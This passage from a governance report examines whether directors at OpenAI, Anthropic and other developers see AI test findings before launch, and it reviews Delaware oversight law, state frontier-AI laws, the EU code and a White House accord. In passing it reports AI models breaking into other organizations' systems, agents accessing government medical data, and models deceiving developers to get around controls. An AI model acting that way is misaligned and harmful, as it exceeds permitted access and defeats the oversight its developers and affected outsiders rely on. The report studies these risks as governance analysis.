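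The RSP's changelog records no approvals or refusals by the Trust. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the changelog covers amendments to the policy, not decisions made under it. The trustees could better report such decisions in their commentary at the end of the annual *Public Benefit Report*.

### Choosing directors

The Trust has used its power to elect directors. In October 2026, loops recorded that Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan held seats that the Trust fills. Kreps presumably held one too, because he was on the board when Anthropic announced Liddell's appointment, and the same three people held the seats that the Trust doesn't fill both then and in October.

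The Trust was slow to use this power. TIME reported in May 2024, citing Anthropic's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the Trust would choose three of five directors by that November. Six months after that date, the board still had only four members. Obsolete treated this as a broken commitment, and Anthropic had not answered its question about the delay by publication. The delay left fewer independent directors to receive the evidence about Opus 4.

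None of the reasons given for the appointments involved a test result. Daniela Amodei praised Liddell's experience in technology, public service and governance, and Hastings was chosen for his leadership and philanthropy. The trustees chose Ben Bernanke as a fellow trustee because of the economic effects of AI. Anthropic announced his appointment on July 9, 2026, three weeks before it disclosed the breaches.

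Narasimhan is the most plausible exception. He is a physician-scientist who joined the board after Liddell, while Anthropic was struggling to interpret its biology tests. The trustees could have wanted someone who knew how to judge ambiguous trial results. But Anthropic had other reasons to want the head of Novartis, including its sales of Claude to drug companies, and it explained the appointment by citing his record of bringing medicines to patients.

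Even without such a link, the appointments could change how the board handles the next finding, because the Trust chose both members of the board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic also describes advising the board and the company's leaders as part of the trustees' job. They could have persuaded Amodei to wait for better safeguards on Mythos, for example, without a vote or a formal request. To confirm that, an outsider would need a dated record of their advice and of management's plans before receiving it.

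## What must a board be told by law, and who can check that it was?

Most of the reporting duties at OpenAI and Anthropic are promises that the companies made themselves and can largely rewrite, and the law adds fairly little. Delaware, where both are incorporated, requires directors to make a real effort to learn about their company's most serious risks but lets them decide what reports they get and when. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but none requires developers to show their directors test results before a launch. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for reports to a board committee, but nobody can enforce it.

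### Delaware's duty of oversight

The duty comes from a 1996 court decision about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Stockholders argued that the directors should have known. Delaware's Court of Chancery thought the stockholders would probably lose, but it described two failures that could make directors personally liable. JD Supra's *Why ‘Mission-Critical’ Risks Create Liability for Corporate Directors* summarizes these as completely failing to set up a reporting system and consciously ignoring red flags.

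In both cases, directors are liable only if they acted in bad faith, not if they were merely careless. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) explains that this matters because Delaware companies routinely put a clause in their charters that protects directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that a failure of oversight is a form of disloyalty. The clause therefore doesn't protect directors who knowingly do without a reporting system.

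*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell Creameries, whose listeria-contaminated ice cream killed three people. Managers had seen positive tests, but no rule required them to tell the board, which had no food safety committee. The Delaware Supreme Court let the stockholders' claim proceed because food safety was the most important risk an ice cream maker faced and the board had no system of its own for monitoring it. OpenAI's old board was in a similar position in 2022, when it relied on Altman to tell it what the safety reviewers had approved.

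The Boeing decision of 2021 followed two crashes of the 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Boeing's board had no committee for aircraft safety. According to the stockholders' complaint, the directors accepted management's assurances after the first crash, and the second came less than five months later. The Court of Chancery let both kinds of claim proceed, and insurers paid $237.5 million to settle. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interprets the case as requiring boards to structure oversight around a company's central safety risks.

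A 2019 case about the drug company Clovis Oncology is even closer to a dispute over an AI evaluation. Stockholders alleged that the directors had seen signs that managers were inflating a cancer drug's trial results by counting responses that the trial's rules excluded. The court let that claim proceed too. It held that boards must exercise oversight "more rigorously" where a risk is critical to the company's mission. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, applies that standard to AI.

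### What happens when a model crosses a threshold?

If managers tell a board that a new model has crossed the company's threshold for cyberattacks, that news alone is not a red flag in the legal sense. The reporting system is supposed to produce such news, and no law forbids building such a model. The news becomes a red flag if the directors also learn that the company lacks the safeguards its own policy requires, or that the tests behind a reassuring result were unsound.

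Directors who hear this and do nothing could be liable. They probably would not be if they questioned the testers, took advice and then approved a launch that ended in disaster, because the court would ask whether they tried in good faith, not whether they were right. If managers hid the result from a board that had a sensible reporting system, the directors would probably not be liable, but the managers may be. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) describes this extension as debated.

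OpenAI and Anthropic would very probably pass the legal test for having a system to inform the board, since OpenAI briefs its Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic sends its board Risk Reports. Delaware law sets no deadline for those briefings or reports. In February 2026, Anthropic stopped promising to give its directors the evidence before each launch, but this probably broke no rule of corporate law.

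Ignoring warnings is the greater danger for these directors after the summer of 2026. Both companies disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. If a similar but worse incident followed, a court could compare the directors' response to these break-ins with the Boeing board's response between the two crashes. OpenAI's decision to have the SSC oversee its investigation helps protect its directors, provided the committee's members did more than listen to reports.

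### Why these suits rarely succeed

The *Caremark* court called its own theory "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and for two decades Delaware judges were reluctant to let such claims proceed, according to ACC Docket's *Managing Caremark Risks*. *Marchand* made them somewhat easier to bring. They remain hard to win, partly because a stockholder has to sue on the company's behalf, and must first ask the board to sue or show that most of its members couldn't consider the request fairly. Any damages go to the company. If a dangerous model happens to do no harm, the company has lost little and there are hardly any damages to recover.

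Courts have also been more willing to blame directors for ignoring illegal conduct than for taking a business risk that went badly. In other areas, regulation gives directors minimum standards. Listed companies' audit committees, for example, must have charters and independent members, and Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* contrasts such rules with the fragmented regulation of AI. The Safra Center says Delaware's courts have set no clear test for which risks are mission-critical. Anthropic would struggle to deny that AI's risks are mission-critical to its business, because its prospectus warns that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

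The duty also does not cover some of the people this report is about. SSC members sit on the committee as directors of a non-profit, which has no stockholders to sue them, so mainly the attorneys general would enforce their duties. Members who also sit on the board of OpenAI's business owe separate duties there. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, and they answer for their conduct under trust law and the terms of their agreement.

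### The newer rules

| Rule | Force | Must directors receive test findings? | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Voluntary way of complying with the binding AI Act | Not model by model; the board or another independent body oversees risk management | No deadline for the board |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | No, only staff complaints | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No | No |
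| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding in stages from January 2027 | No, only staff complaints | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Yes, through a board committee | No deadline |

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and their main duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. In California, such a developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. AGORA's text of *California SB 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe how the company approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy". The framework must also cover "internal governance practices", which could mean a board vote or a meeting between two executives.

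A developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results "before, or concurrently with," a launch. The same law gives outside directors no right to see the results before the public gets this summary.

But SB 53 can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. If OpenAI promised, in the framework it publishes under the law, to give the SSC every test report a week before launch, missing that deadline would break state law. California could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million, and stockholders suing the board for poor oversight could point to the illegal conduct that courts look for. A company can avoid this risk by leaving the board out of its framework, so the law may discourage the precise promises that an overseer needs.

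New York's law is nearly the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul thought the original RAISE Act was too broad and too vague, and the legislature aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a state office, compared with 15 days in California. New York officials could therefore learn of an incident well before the developer's next scheduled board meeting.

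The definition of an incident is narrow. A break-in by a model that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion of damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, and did so in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. Some of the 2026 escapes might not have qualified.

Illinois goes furthest on checking by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor must report, among other things, any material deviation from the law's requirements and a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins suggests board or committee oversight as one possible control, but the law doesn't require it. Illinois does require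 large developers to report to officers and directors every quarter on concerns that staff raise through an anonymous internal channel. Anyone a complaint implicates is left out, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. SB 53 has a similar rule. These complaints are the only kind of safety information that state law guarantees to directors, and a complaint about a launch could easily reach them two months after the launch.

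The EU code, published in July 2025, says more about boards than any of the state laws. Signatories assign oversight of severe risks to the board in its role of supervising executives (the "management body in its supervisory function") or to another suitable independent body. The body with oversight is also meant to get assurance that the company's risk process works. Signatories send their report on each model to the EU's AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the market, and the code doesn't require the board to read it first. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

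The accord has the clearest wording on boards. Each company promised to "designate an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee and receive reports", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The reports come from the staff who run the safety controls and from internal and external auditors and evaluators, and the committee must make sure the company fixes any problems they find. This would give directors a source of information other than the chief executive. The promise doesn't mention releases, so a committee could satisfy it by meeting once a year to review old audits.

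Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It does not set up a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). Outsiders also cannot look to other federal guidance for a rule on boards. The leading developers met officials at the White House in August to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models, but the government kept the resulting rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

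The existing bodies also may not fit the accord. The SSC is a committee of the non-profit's board, not the PBC's. Anthropic's safety and risk committee seems a natural choice, but it would need a right to reports that the RSP doesn't give it. The accord gives nothing to the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, because the trust is not a board committee.

### How other developers compare

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI each published a safety framework in 2025. The table shows what the companies promised in those versions. SB 53 requires yearly reviews, so the companies may have changed their frameworks since.

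| Developer | Who receives findings before a release | Role of the board of directors | Signed the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council | None stated | Yes, as Google |
| Meta | Senior decision-makers within the company | None stated | Yes |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | General oversight of the framework | No |
| xAI | Staff responsible for particular risks | None stated | Yes |

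None of the four promised to give its directors the results for a particular model before launch. By comparison, OpenAI's promise to brief the SSC is unusual, as was the rule Anthropic dropped in February 2026. Directors at Google, Meta and Microsoft have to oversee advertising or office software as well as frontier AI, which is a reason to have a specialist committee. The accord would require one at two of them.

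The committee's independence would vary by company. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta and could replace a director who objected to a launch. xAI is now part of SpaceX, a rocket company, so its committee might have to come from SpaceX's board.

### Who could check?

California's attorney general can enforce SB 53 and the state's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, and Delaware's attorney general can enforce that state's own terms with OpenAI. They have the strongest legal powers of any outsider, but neither has a comparable agreement with Anthropic about who sees test results. The state laws don't let members of the public sue, so if an attorney general misses a breach or decides not to pursue it, nobody else can bring a case under those laws.

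An auditor in Illinois would be better placed to check whether and when the board was told. The company must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, though it can insist that the auditor read the material on its premises and take no notes. The auditor could ask when a test report was written, when the board received it and when the launch took place. But the audit covers compliance with the law and the company's framework. If the framework doesn't commit the company to telling the board anything, the auditor has no breach to report. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, so readers might at least learn whether the board has a role in the process.

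Anthropic's share offering has created another check, because anyone who buys a share can ask to inspect certain company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing on some credible evidence. Since 2025, Delaware law has focused this right on formal documents, including minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials directors received for their decisions. These would show what Anthropic's board saw before a launch. But the company can demand confidentiality, and there may be no papers to hand over if directors made no decision about a model. The right doesn't extend to the Trust's own files.

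Securities filings reach more people but contain less detail. A listed company must tell investors each year how its board oversees risk, and it can be sued if the description is misleading. It can satisfy the rule with a paragraph that names a committee, without listing the test results the committee received or how many times a safety committee met. Investors who dislike what they read can't outvote the founders, and the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik concluded that they could do "nothing" if management wasn't up to the job. OpenAI has no public stockholders yet.

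Staff are the people most likely to know if managers have misled a board. The Illinois law forbids retaliation against employees who disclose a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. This protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group would presumably qualify, but the assistant who compiles the directors' papers might not, even though they could see that someone had removed a page.

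Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside experts work inside their companies, and both had begun by November. These embedded evaluators could see both the tests and the people who run them. An evaluator with the access that METR has at Anthropic can compare the raw results with the report that managers wrote from them, which no attorney general or stockholder could do in time for a launch. Neither company has announced that evaluators have a right to see what the board was then sent.

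Evaluators could fill that gap by reporting to the board directly, as envisaged in the accord. A director who had read METR's own account of a test could tell whether management's summary left out the bad news. But neither law nor the accord stops a company from ending an evaluator's access, and an evaluator that wants to keep its access may soften its criticism. A rule that only the independent directors could end that access would help.

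### Should the company decide at all?

These checks all assume that the company makes the final decision. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it "incredibly worrying" that the choice was OpenAI's. A company earns more if it has the best model on the market, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a rival that is behind may not. Jackson also notes that OpenAI had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

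One reader replied that only a model's creator can decide not to release it. This is a weak defence, since drug companies need a regulator's permission to sell the medicines they create. People who never use a model can be harmed if it helps someone attack a hospital, and they have no vote for any director.

The better case for leaving the decision with companies is practical, because developers know their models best and can act fast, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra in August. A government office might need months to hire people who could judge the same evidence, and that delay could keep defenders from using the model to find and fix security flaws. Robles (2026) also reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Officials with that outlook might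 approve nearly everything, and a company could then point to the approval when critics asked what its own directors had done.

The argument from speed has limited force, because a government power to block a release would still let a company pause on its own and would slow only the launches it wanted to go ahead with. The worry about weak regulators is more serious. American aviation regulators certified the 737 MAX after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing's own employees. Yet the court declined to dismiss the claims against Boeing's directors despite that certification, so an official permit need not excuse a board from asking its own questions.

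A government veto therefore makes most sense as an addition to the board's power, and for the few models that reach a developer's highest threshold. A mistake in releasing one of these models would harm outsiders most, and there are few enough of them for a small expert office to examine properly. The accord's signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on October 4, or by about the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).
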